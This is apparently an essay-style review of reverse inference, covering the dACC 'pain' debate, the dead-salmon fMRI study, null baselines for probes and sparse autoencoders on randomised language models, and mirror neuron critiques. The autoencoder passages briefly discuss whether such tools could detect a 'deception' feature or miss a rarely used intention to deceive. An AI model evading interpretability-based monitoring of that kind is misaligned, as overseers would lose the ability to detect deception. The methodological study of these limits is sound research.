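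Yarkoni (2015) made the same comparison across the whole brain in a second post, *Still not selective*. With the even prior, the posteriors for "pain" ran from about 0.70 to 0.90. With a prior of 3.5 per cent, the share of Neurosynth studies that use the word, the highest posteriors, in the posterior insula, were between 0.15 and 0.20, and most of the dACC was no higher than 0.10. "Motor", which occurs in about 18 per cent of studies, had a higher posterior in the dACC than "pain" did, although its Z-scores there were mostly lower. A Bayes factor of 4.6 would raise the probability of "pain" from 3.5 to only about 14 per cent, which is still below the prior for "motor".

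### Which prior to use

Lieberman and Eisenberger knew that the even prior was artificial. They warned that a posterior of 0.82 does not mean an 82 per cent chance that the activity came from a pain study. They defended the even prior by arguing that it prevents common terms from overwhelming rare ones.

Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) developed this defence in *Reply to Wager et al*, arguing that the hand count underestimated the role of pain because it ignored hit rates, the share of studies on a topic that report activity at the location. Neurosynth holds up to five times as many studies for cognitive terms as for pain terms. As an invented example, suppose 400 pain studies have a hit rate of 19 per cent and 2,000 memory studies have a hit rate of 5 per cent. Then 100 memory studies and only 76 pain studies report activity at the location, although a pain study is almost four times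 as likely to do so. In their own count, 18 per cent of 240 studies at the disputed point were about pain. After they corrected for the number of studies on each topic, the share rose to 34 per cent, and the largest share for any cognitive term was 7 per cent.

The correction is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a region responds to. As in BrainMap, the number of studies on a topic reflects what researchers chose to study, not what the dACC does. An even prior removes this influence. The Bayes factor also removes it, without assuming that half of all studies are about pain.

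Neurosynth's base rate is the right prior for inferring what a study in the database is probably about when it reports activity in the anterior cingulate, which is a question about the literature. Yarkoni himself doubted that the 3.5 per cent reflects how often pain occurs outside the scanner, and suggested that the true figure could be ten times higher.

When a researcher finds dACC activity in a new experiment and wants to know whether the participants were in pain, the right prior depends on the task, as with Broca's area, so neither of the disputed priors is right. Yarkoni's examples are a purely visual task, for which one might set the probability of pain at 0.01, and a task in which one is already 90 per cent sure of pain. The table applies the Bayes factor of 4.6 to these cases and to the two disputed priors.

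| Source of the prior | Prior for pain | Posterior after dACC activity |
|---|---|---|
| Visual task, nothing touches the participant | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Share of Neurosynth studies | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Neurosynth's even prior | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Task very likely to hurt | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the top row pain remains very unlikely, and in the bottom row it was already very likely. The activity could change a researcher's mind only when the task leaves real doubt about pain, and few experiments do. Lieberman and Eisenberger's claim that pain is "the only psychological phenomenon that can be reliably inferred" from dACC activity is about actual experiments, so assuming an even prior can't support it. Their weaker claim, that dACC activity is stronger evidence for pain than for conflict or salience, does not depend on a prior.

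### Objections to the Bayes factor itself

Other objections apply whichever prior one chooses. Neurosynth records words, and a word in an abstract is only a rough sign of what participants experienced. "Salience", for example, has several meanings, and some authors call the dACC the anterior midcingulate cortex. Yarkoni thinks treating terms as stand-ins for mental processes is usually reasonable for loose claims, but not for claims to have found a region's function.

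He also criticised ranking terms by Z-score. A Z-score depends on both effect size and the amount of data, so a weak association in many studies can score higher than a strong association in a few. He compared this to a drug trial with 3,000 patients, which may produce a smaller p-value than a psychotherapy trial with 100 even if the drug works no better. When he ranked terms by posterior probability at several points in the dACC, "pain" was often not at the top. At one point "experiencing" had 0.86 and "pain" 0.82, and at another the top terms were "aversive" and "anxiety disorders", both with 0.79.

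Lieberman and Eisenberger chose Z-scores because posteriors are unstable for terms with few studies. Yarkoni agrees that they are unstable, but he would withhold judgment about such terms until there is more data. The number of studies can't explain all of Lieberman and Eisenberger's results, since "executive" had more studies than "pain" and still scored lower.

Pain may also have an advantage unrelated to the dACC. Experimenters can reliably cause strong pain by heating a participant's skin, but a photograph meant to cause disgust or fear usually produces only a mild feeling, so pain studies would probably report dACC activity more often than fear studies even if the dACC played the same part in both. Yarkoni found that pain exceeded almost every other term across large areas of the brain, far beyond the regions that researchers connect with pain, which suggests that this bias is real.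 The true Bayes factor for pain may therefore be lower than 4.6, although nobody has a good way to correct for the bias.

The result also depends on which topics pain is compared with. Lieberman and Eisenberger's main analysis compared pain with executive control, conflict and salience, but left out fear, reward and autonomic control (the regulation of heartbeat, sweating and similar functions), all of which have reverse associations with the dACC. Yarkoni compared studies of pain directly with studies of other topics. He found that pain activated the region more often than emotion or touch did, but there was no clear difference between pain and fear, autonomic control or salience. Each of these comparisons uses only a few hundred studies, so he could have missed a real difference.

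Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had meant "selective" in the weak sense that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other terms of interest do, and that they could equally well have used "preferentially activated" in the title. They grouped fear and autonomic responses with pain because they considered all of them part of an alarm system. Yarkoni objected that, under this definition, one could publish a paper calling the dACC selective for fear and another calling it selective for reward, simply by choosing the comparisons. He proposed that a region is selective for a function only if its association with every other readily available candidate is negligible. The dACC does not meet this standard, and most of the cortex would not either.

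### Whether a region has one function

Wager and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that there is no reason to expect one or two words to describe what all of the dACC's roughly 550 million neurons do. Single-cell recordings have found neurons there that respond during foraging, attention, emotion, movement and the expectation of reward, and only a small minority respond to pain. Torre and colleagues answered that half a century of lesion studies and single-cell recordings in several species had shown that the dACC is central to pain. Both claims can be true, because a region could be necessary for the unpleasantness of pain even if most of its cells had other functions.

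At the end of their paper, Lieberman and Eisenberger speculated that the dACC responds more broadly, to threats to survival-related goals, and cited studies in which hunger, thirst, breathlessness and social rejection activated it. The critics pointed out that a region that responds to all of these is not selective for pain. But the proposal does describe a function the region might have, whereas "pain" only names a condition that activates it. Theories that the dACC monitors conflict or learns the value of actions also propose a function.

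In an experiment reported by Silvestrini (2020), participants performed a Stroop task, which requires them to override an automatic response, and then received painful stimuli. A difficult task increased the pain that followed. A pattern of activity in the anterior midcingulate cortex that predicted performance on the task reappeared during pain, and it predicted how much the brain's pain-related responses would increase. Silvestrini concluded that pain and executive control use different networks that partly share a location. A researcher who looked only at the region's average activity could easily have missed the difference between them.

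De la Vega and colleagues, a group that included Wager and Yarkoni, tried to map the medial frontal cortex, the larger area that contains the dACC, without starting from a theory of what it does. They divided it into 15,259 small cubes and grouped the cubes that tended, across studies, to be active alongside the same other parts of the brain. This produced three zones from back to front, which they split into nine subregions.

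To find out what each subregion responds to, they replaced single words with topics, sets of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. "Memory" with "load", for instance, suggests working memory, while "memory" with "retrieval" suggests memory for events. They then trained a program to predict from 35 psychological topics whether a study had reported activity in a given subregion.

The rear zone was most strongly associated with movement, and the front zone with reward, social processing and memory for events. The middle zone, which includes the dACC, was associated with cognitive control, pain and negative emotion. All four subregions of the middle zone were significantly associated with both pain and cognitive control. Pain was most strongly associated with the lower rear subregion, and working memory with the two upper ones. This partly agrees with Lieberman and Eisenberger, who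 had also found pain lower down and cognitive terms higher up, but the lower subregions were also associated with fear and reward.

A single label leaves out information that improves the program's predictions. De la Vega and colleagues scored its accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The average score was 0.54 with only the best topic for each subregion, and 0.61 with all 35 topics. The maps come from the same abstracts and peaks as Lieberman and Eisenberger's, so some of the error may be due to the crude data. The maps show regions that each take part in several processes, and processes that each involve several regions, with differences of degree between neighbouring regions.

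## A dead salmon, untrained networks and signals that nothing uses

Researchers who disagreed about Broca's area and the anterior cingulate assumed that the reported activity was real and that the brain used it. But an active spot on a scan may be noise, or the activity may carry real information that has no effect on what the system does.

### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported scanning the brain of a dead salmon. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest. They then used standard software to look for places where the signal was higher during the photographs than during rest.

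The software runs a separate statistical test on each voxel, a small cube of the image. Bennett and colleagues searched 8,064 voxels. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests, and if the voxel belonged to a group of at least three. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

With 8,064 tests and a threshold of one in a thousand, chance should produce about eight false positives. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 99.97 per cent. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels, so the same threshold would produce about 130 false positives. The tests are not independent, because neighbouring voxels share noise and the software deliberately blurs the image. False positives therefore tend to occur in clumps, so requiring a minimum cluster size removes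 fewer of them than it would if they were scattered.

Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two corrections for the number of tests. One limits the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the image. The simplest method divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which here would require a result with a probability of about six in a million. The researchers used a less severe method that takes the smoothness of the image into account. The other correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. No voxel was significant under either correction at 5 per cent, or even at 25 per cent. The false discovery rate was too high because chance would account for about eight of the original sixteen voxels, or half.

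Bennett, Baird and colleagues published a longer account under the same title in the *Journal of Serendipitous and Unexpected Results*. By their figures, 347 of 490 fMRI papers from 2008 in five journals, or 71 per cent, had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had done so. Some of the published peaks in Neurosynth are therefore probably noise. Noise peaks should turn up in pain studies about as often as in any others, which would make every region look slightly less selective than it is.

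Craig Bennett told Live Science that he had aimed the salmon poster at "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics", but people often cite it as proof that fMRI doesn't work. Some bloggers even concluded that the fish was still thinking, according to the site's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. *Go Figure* (2025) attributes much of the misreading to the study's only picture of the results, which showed the active voxels before correction but not the empty image after it. A new salmon scan in the same paper also found active voxels before correction and none after it.

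### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can find meaningless structure in a language model's activity, even though it contains no scanner noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a dead salmon as a case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. In a simple example, the study replaced the weights of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random numbers. It then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tested many patterns of activity for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but correcting for the number of tests removes them, as it did with the salmon.

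Correction doesn't help in the harder cases, because there the signal is real. An untrained network's weights are random but fixed, so a review containing "dreadful" produces different activity from one containing "delightful". A probe can learn the difference even though the network has learned nothing about films or words.

The same thing happens with sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of openly available language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models. They randomised everything in some copies and kept the trained embeddings in others. Embeddings are the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each word or part of a word. A language model then wrote labels for 100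 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers gave the language model only the label and pieces of text with some words marked, and asked whether those were the words that activate the feature.

For the largest model, labels from the trained and randomised versions scored about equally well, but for the smallest, the trained version's labels scored better. In a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the labels scored close to chance. A good score therefore requires consistent input, but it doesn't require the network to have learned anything.

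Features in the randomised models mostly responded to one word or a few, so a label such as "responds to the word *fraud*" can be accurate. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. This difference distinguished trained from random networks, but the label scores did not. A high label score for the "deception" feature in the accounts example would not show whether it responds to the idea of deception or only to a few words that often go with it.

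Heap and colleagues mention two earlier studies with more encouraging results. In one, label scores clearly distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. In the other, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is a special case because any particular word is rare and usually means something, so text already has the kind of sparse structure that autoencoders detect, and a random network can preserve it. A chess position has no units that correspond to ideas like a fork in the way that words correspond to meanings.

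Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the feature directions at random, a second kept them close to a random starting point, and a third fixed at random which activity triggers each feature. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on whether single features pick out known concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

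The baselines are only partly random, since the rest of each autoencoder still learns. In the second version, the directions could also move far enough to pick up a substantial part of a learned direction. The near-tie therefore shows that these tests give high scores to autoencoders that have learned much less, not that normal autoencoders learn nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity that they had generated from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found almost only the most common directions. If the same holds in language models, an autoencoder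 is most likely to miss concepts that the model rarely uses, and these might well include an intention to deceive. This failure is not inevitable, because the fourth kind recovered nearly all the directions when they were equally common.

### What a null baseline must hold fixed

A null baseline is a version of the experiment without the thing the researcher claims to have found. It is informative only if everything else that could produce the result stays the same. For a network, that includes the architecture, the texts, the method of analysis, the size of the probe and perhaps the scale of the weights. Heap and colleagues gave their random weights the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and these networks resembled the trained model more closely than the original networks did before training.

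Different baselines answer different questions:

| What the baseline randomises | What it holds fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which label goes with which text | The trained network and its activity | Does the activity match the labels better than chance would allow? |
| All the weights | Architecture, texts and method | Did training produce the result? |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The trained embeddings as well | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
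| An autoencoder's feature directions | The trained network and the rest of the autoencoder | Does the result depend on the directions the autoencoder learned? |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to, say, 100 randomised ones, and count how many of the randomised networks do at least as well. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 101. With only 20 randomised networks, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, which is below 0.05. The test doesn't require training another language model, so it is practical for large ones too.

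In one experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activity whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although those on later layers came closer to doing so. In a second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

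The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activity as it read their names. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, which already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, while the trained layers improved on the embeddings slightly. This supports the claim that the model's layers build up some representation of location, but their contribution would have looked much larger in a comparison with guessing.

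The right baseline depends on the claim. A developer who only wants to flag texts about fraud may not care whether a random network would support an equally good detector. But comparison with a random network is essential to a claim that the model has learned a concept of deception. The comparison is also worth making for methods that intervene on a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which those methods also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

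### Information that the system does not use

A signal may pass all these tests and still play no part in what the system does. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision. Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode the category of an object that people were looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the objects. Decoding alone would have made all of these areas look equally involved in the judgment.

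A link to behaviour is stronger evidence than decoding, but it is still a correlation. An area might predict people's answers because it receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere. An area that doesn't predict them might contribute to some other task, such as reaching for an object. Researchers have to change an area's activity to find out whether it contributes to a task.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), whom Hu and colleagues cite on this point, dispute the inference that the brain represents whatever a decoder can read from its activity. One reason to doubt it is that a decoder can combine signals from many voxels in whatever way best predicts the answer, and the experimenter gives it the correct answers during training. The rest of the brain has neither advantage and receives only what its own connections pass on. A decoder can therefore succeed with a pattern that the brain doesn't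 use, but a pattern represents a category for the brain only if the brain uses it to tell that category from others.

Researchers also found a gap in language models between the information that can be decoded and the information the model uses. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) showed that models encode linguistic properties even when the task they were trained on does not require them. Elazar and colleagues (2021) developed amnesic probing, which tests for use directly by removing information about a property from the model's activity and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. As Hu and colleagues summarise the result, how accurately a probe can decode a property does not necessarily track how much it matters to the model's behaviour. Like ablation, the removal can disturb more than its target, so a fair test also needs a comparison in which researchers remove a similar amount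 of unrelated activity.

Later studies have often combined probing with interventions. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a long series of rearrangements, then examined the models with both probes and activation patching.

Some of their models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then computed which of the remaining orders was correct. In these models, probes could decode this parity from the early layers. When the researchers patched activity in the middle layers, the models gave orders with the wrong parity, as expected. In the other models, probes could decode parity only at the last layer or not at all, and the patching results also fitted a different method. Probing and patching agreed in every model, but Li and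 colleagues caution that such results are necessary but not sufficient to identify the method a model uses.

The agreement is not guaranteed in less tidy settings. Some newer models reason in internal states instead of in words, and researchers have proposed explanations of how those states lead to the models' answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2026 that casts doubt on these explanations, because the states often did not cause the answers.

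### A target printed in the prompt

A probe can also succeed by detecting a signal other than the one the researcher meant to detect. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) investigated whether a language model represents the option it does not choose. The question comes from neuroscience, where researchers found that when rats pause at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus sometimes represents positions further along one path and then the other, as if the animal were trying them out.

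Sion gave a Google model, Gemma-4-31B, written rules for moving between states, with rewards at the ends of the paths. The model had to answer with one of two first moves, A or B. Sion planned to record its activity just before the answer and train a probe to identify the state at the end of the path not taken. Before recording anything, Sion checked whether a simple program could identify that state from the text alone. In all 300 trial problems, it was the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could therefore have identified it from the printed rewards, even if the model's activity held no trace of an imagined path.

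Sion replaced the target with a state in the middle of the path the model did not choose. The probe had to choose among six candidates and be right on both of two related problems, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. It was right on 2 per cent of the 293 pairs that Sion had set aside for a single final test. A program that used only simple features of the text and the model's actual choice was right on 19.5 per cent. The probe's failure is weak evidence about the model, because later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt.

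An improved probe did much better, reaching 69 per cent on pairs in the development data. But there were only two states at that depth, one on each path, so anyone who could tell which was on the chosen path could identify the other by elimination. A program that did this scored 82 per cent. The improved probe's success was therefore no evidence that the model represented the path it had rejected.

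The third design removed this shortcut. Sion wrote pairs of problems in which the model's best choice, the candidate states and the text of the chosen path were the same, but the state that led onwards along the rejected path differed. In the main version, the candidate names came before the lines that differed, so the model's activity at those names was identical too. A probe that relied on those names and the choice would be right half the time.

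The planned scoring also contained an error. Sion had meant to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both problems, and to take 25 per cent as chance. But the right answer switches between the two problems, so a probe that always switches its answer too, and gets the first one right only by chance, will be right in both half the time. In simulations of such a probe, the original rule gave a false positive every time. Sion corrected this before recording any activity for the new design by scoring each problem separately against 50 per cent.

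After more training data and a change of layer, the probe passed a check that it could read the chosen path, picking the correct state from twelve candidates 89 per cent of the time. On the rejected path it was right 52 per cent of the time, not significantly better than chance. When the differing lines came before the candidate names, it was right 70 per cent of the time, so it could decode some information about the rejected path under that ordering. Sion treats these last results as exploratory, and they come from one model and one kind of probe. They don't show that the model fails to represent the option it rejects. The 70 per cent result also isn't evidence that the model imagined the path, because a solver with the full rules could find the right state by working backwards from the rewards.

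## Mirror neurons: whether cells active in doing and in watching explain understanding

Mirror neurons are the best-known example of a real brain signal whose function is disputed. In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma, Italy, discovered cells that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it watches a person do so, which they later named mirror neurons. Other laboratories have since recorded such cells, and their existence in monkeys is not in doubt. Many researchers concluded that monkeys and people understand an action by simulating it with the cells they would use to perform it, but others dispute this.

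### What the Parma group recorded

Mirror neurons were found in area F5, in the lower part of the macaque's premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. Di Pellegrino and colleagues already knew that many F5 cells fire when a monkey grasps, holds or tears something. In *Understanding motor events* (1992), they reported that many of these cells also fired when the monkey watched an experimenter perform similar actions, such as picking up food from a table. They concluded that premotor neurons can retrieve movements on the basis of "the meaning of the observed actions", so the first report of the cells already linked them to understanding.

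Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996), in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, used electrodes to record from 532 neurons in area F5 of two monkeys. The monkeys reached for raisins, pieces of apple and other small objects. They also watched an experimenter perform actions such as grasping food, putting it down, handing it to a colleague, waving, or making a threatening gesture. Ninety-two neurons, or 17 per cent, fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched.

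These cells responded to the sight of a hand or mouth acting on an object. Food alone had no effect, and a mimed grasp or a grasp with pliers had little or none. Just over half of the cells responded to the sight of only one kind of action. Gallese and colleagues then compared the observed action each cell responded to with the performed action during which it fired.

| Match between the action seen and the action performed | Neurons | Share |
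|---|---|---|
| Strict: same action, performed in the same way | 29 | 32% |
| Broad: related actions, but not identical | 56 | 61% |
| No clear relation | 7 | 8% |

The broad matches are looser than the name "mirror" suggests. Forty-six of the 56 cells fired when the monkey performed one kind of action, but responded to the sight of two or more kinds. Only three seemed to follow the goal of an action regardless of the means, firing when the monkey grasped with its hand and when it saw a person grasp with either hand or mouth. In *I Know What You Are Doing*, Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001) nevertheless found the broadly matching cells particularly interesting, because they thought these cells generalised the goal of an action across many instances of it.

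The match would mean little if the monkeys had been moving slightly while they watched. Gallese and colleagues therefore measured the electrical activity of several hand and mouth muscles, and found none while the monkeys watched. They also recorded from 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex, which controls the muscles more directly, and none responded to the experimenter's actions. The mirror neurons did not seem to be preparing a movement either. They stopped firing when the experimenter moved the food towards the monkey, and started again only when the monkey reached for it.

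### Five steps from a match to understanding

The argument from these recordings to understanding has five steps.

1. When a monkey grasps something, certain F5 cells fire, and their activity represents grasping.
2. The same cells fire when the monkey watches a person grasp something.
3. Watching therefore evokes the monkey's own representation of grasping.
4. The monkey knows what its own grasping leads to.
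5. It therefore understands what the person is doing, by way of the representation it uses for its own movements.

The third step is a reverse inference. Earlier experiments had linked the activity of F5 cells with the monkey's own movements, so activity during watching seemed to show that the monkey was representing such a movement. But the second step also shows that these cells are active when the monkey's hand is still, which makes their activity a less selective sign of its own movements. The cells might represent grasping by anyone, or they might link the sight of a grasp to a useful response. The last step then assumes that the activity produces the monkey's understanding and does not merely follow from it. (The same two questions would arise if one feature in a language model were active both when it read about a lie and when it told one.)

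Gallese and colleagues were fairly cautious, proposing understanding as one possible function of the cells, alongside learning by imitation. They defined understanding modestly as recognising that someone is performing an action, telling it apart from similar actions, and using this information to act appropriately. They did not test whether the monkeys could do any of this.

Gallese and colleagues also described a possible alternative. Cells in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe, respond to much the same hand actions as mirror neurons do, but do not seem to fire when the monkey moves. They suggested that these cells might represent the meaning of an action while F5 represents it for practical use, or that the two areas might be successive stages of one analysis. If the first suggestion is right, a monkey could understand an action without F5.

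By 2001 Rizzolatti, Fogassi and Gallese were making the stronger claim that we understand an action "because the motor representation of that action is activated in our brain". They allowed that other processes might contribute, but held that the direct match between seeing an action and doing it was primary.

### Extending the theory to speech, empathy and autism

Gallese and colleagues cited two experiments as evidence that the theory applied to humans. In one, researchers stimulated people's motor cortex with a magnetic pulse, which makes muscles twitch. The twitches were stronger when participants watched someone grasp an object, but only in muscles they would have used for the same movement. In the other, people watched grasping while blood flow increased in Broca's area, part of which anatomists regard as the human counterpart of F5. Gallese and colleagues speculated that this area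 might also contain cells that respond to the mouth movements of speech. This fitted the older motor theory of speech perception, according to which listeners recognise speech by working out how the speaker moved their mouth.

Neither experiment recorded from single cells. A voxel that is active both when a person acts and when they watch may contain some cells for acting and others for watching, and no mirror neurons. Poldrack's count had shown that activity in Broca's area is weak evidence even for language. More recently, according to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, researchers have observed mirror activity directly in neurons of surgical patients. But most human studies still measure whole regions. *Similar Sensorimotor Activations with and without Virtual Limbs*, a 2026 study, uses "mirror neuron system" as shorthand for such regions and makes no claim about their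 cells.

Researchers soon applied the theory to social abilities. Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, extended it from actions to intentions. In the 2007 article on swing voters, Iacoboni and his co-writers interpreted activity in the inferior frontal cortex as empathy with a candidate. Other researchers linked mirror neurons to imitation, altruism and the appreciation of music. Kilner and Lemon (2013), in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, noted that someone had called mirror neurons "the most hyped concept in neuroscience" the year before.

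The mirror neuron theory had its clearest practical consequences when it was extended to autism. If people understand others by mirroring them, a faulty mirror system might explain why autistic people have social difficulties. Early studies found differences in the relevant regions, but later ones have not consistently supported this "broken mirror" hypothesis, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mirror Neurons*. Even so, a 2025 review, *The Long and Winding Road to Understanding Autism*, still presents mirror neurons as a neural basis for empathy and their disruption as a possible cause of autistic people's difficulties.

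### The missing test in monkeys

The most thorough criticism came from Gregory Hickok's *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009). Hickok began with F5 cells that fire when a monkey merely sees an object it could grasp. Rizzolatti's group thought that the monkey recognises the object elsewhere in its brain and that F5 links the sight of it to a suitable grip. Hickok saw no reason to interpret F5 responses to actions differently. He argued that the default assumption should be that F5 links sights and sounds with movements, and that defenders of the theory need evidence that mirror neurons do more.

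The obvious test is to disable F5 and see whether the monkey still recognises actions. Fogassi and colleagues had shown in 2001 that disrupting F5 impairs grasping, but nobody had reported a matching loss of recognition. Rizzolatti and Craighero argued in 2004 that the test was not feasible. They reasoned that some mirror neurons would survive, because they occur in both hemispheres and in the parietal lobe, and that monkeys might also recognise actions in other ways. Destroying the whole mirror system, they argued, would cause such general damage that the results would be hard to interpret.

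Hickok replied that if the motor system underlies understanding, damage that impairs a monkey's grasping should impair its understanding of grasping to a similar degree. This prediction is too strict, because a system with spare capacity could lose one part and still perform one of its functions. But defenders who appeal to other ways of recognising actions also weaken the claim that understanding depends on mirror neurons.

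Without such a test, defenders relied on three recording experiments, each meant to show that mirror neurons respond to an action's meaning rather than its appearance.

- **Sounds.** Kohler and colleagues found that 15 per cent of mirror neurons responded to the sound of an action alone, such as cracking a peanut or tearing paper.
- **Hidden grasps.** Umiltà and colleagues had the experimenter reach behind a screen. More than half of the cells they tested still fired if the monkey knew that an object was there.
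- **Eating or placing.** Fogassi and colleagues found cells in the parietal lobe that fired when a monkey grasped food to eat it but not when it grasped something to put it in a container, or the reverse. The difference persisted when the container was next to the monkey's mouth, so that the two movements were nearly the same. Some cells showed the same preference when the monkey watched.

Hickok offered a simpler explanation for each result. A monkey that has often heard a peanut crack while breaking one may associate the sound with the movement. A monkey that remembers an object behind a screen can respond as if it saw the object. A monkey about to eat may open its mouth, salivate and expect the feel of food, so a cell that seems to distinguish goals may only be responding to these expectations. Watching someone else about to eat could trigger the same expectations by association.

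Hickok's explanations are possible, but he did not show that they are correct. One of his arguments is also weak. He reasoned that if the 15 per cent of cells that respond to sound might represent meaning, the other 85 per cent do not. A reviewer called this "totally nonsense", because a cell can represent the meaning of an action the monkey sees without responding to its sound. Hickok's more important point is that none of the three experiments measured understanding. The monkeys never had to show, for instance by choosing between two responses, that they knew what the experimenter was doing.

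In 2007 Tkach and colleagues also weakened one of the original controls by finding mirror neurons in the monkey's primary motor cortex, where Gallese and colleagues had found none. The monkeys may therefore have been generating a movement command while watching and holding it back before it reached the muscles.

### People who understand actions they cannot perform

In humans the evidence is more direct, because people with brain damage can say or show what they understand. If people recognise actions by simulating them, those who can no longer perform an action should have trouble recognising it. Hickok reviewed several studies of patients with damage to one hemisphere, some of whom had limb apraxia, a difficulty with skilled movements not caused by weakness or paralysis.

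The prediction partly holds across groups of patients but less well for individuals. Negri and colleagues tested 37 patients and found a correlation of 0.58 between using objects and recognising mimed actions, so each ability accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Some patients could use objects but not recognise the mimed actions, and others showed the opposite pattern. In a study of 22 patients by Tessari and colleagues, one patient scored 20 per cent on recognising actions and 100 per cent on using objects, while another scored 100 per cent on recognition and 57 per cent on use. Pazzaglia and colleagues found severe difficulty recognising gestures in 14 of 21 patients with limb apraxia, but none in the other seven.

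A patient who recognises actions perfectly but performs them badly shows that recognition does not require an intact ability to perform. This evidence has limits, because patients' brains adjust after damage and no injury removes the motor system entirely. The correlation between performing and recognising actions across the group is also weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because large injuries tend to impair several abilities at once, and some tests of performance asked patients to copy a gesture, which they must first recognise.

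Speech gives the clearest results. Paul Broca's first patient, Leborne, could say little more than "tan" but understood almost everything people said to him. In a later study, nine people with Broca's aphasia, who speak with great difficulty, did as well as healthy people on a test of 236 spoken words. Such patients often do poorly when asked to judge whether two nonsense syllables, such as "ba" and "da", are the same. But Miceli and colleagues found 19 patients who failed this kind of test and still matched every spoken word to the right picture, and nine with the opposite pattern. The syllable test therefore seems to depend on an ability that people don't need for understanding words, perhaps working memory.

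Hickok concluded that the motor theory of speech perception was wrong "in any strong form". He accepted that the motor system might help listeners somewhat, for example in background noise.

Hickok also asked what it would mean for a motor representation to supply an action's meaning. The same movement of tipping a bottle over a glass can be pouring, filling, emptying, spilling or defying an order not to pour. A person can also fill a glass with entirely different movements, by turning on a tap or asking someone else to do it. He argued that if mirror neurons represent movements, they cannot distinguish these meanings, and if they represent goals, the understanding does not come from a representation of movement. The parietal cells that distinguish eating from placing suggest an intermediate possibility, that cells represent a movement together with its likely next step. This would help an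 observer predict what happens next, but not tell whether someone was spilling a drink or defying an order.

Hickok developed his critique into a book and publicly debated Gallese at New York University in 2015. Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) describes the debate as friendly but the backlash in the field as much harsher, and reports that mirror neurons then largely dropped out of scientific discussion.

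### How cells could learn to match

If mirror neurons did not evolve for understanding, something else must explain why they match what an animal sees with what it does. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that they acquire the match through associative learning, the process by which a dog comes to connect a bell with food. A young monkey usually sees its own hand while it grasps, so cells that respond to the sight of a grasping hand are active at the same time as cells that produce the grasp, and the connections between them strengthen. Eventually the sight of someone else's hand is enough to activate the cells for grasping. People can learn matches for movements they cannot see themselves make, such as facial expressions, when someone imitates them. *Mirror Neurons* (Cook, Bird and colleagues, 2014), which Heyes co-wrote, sets out the evidence for this account.

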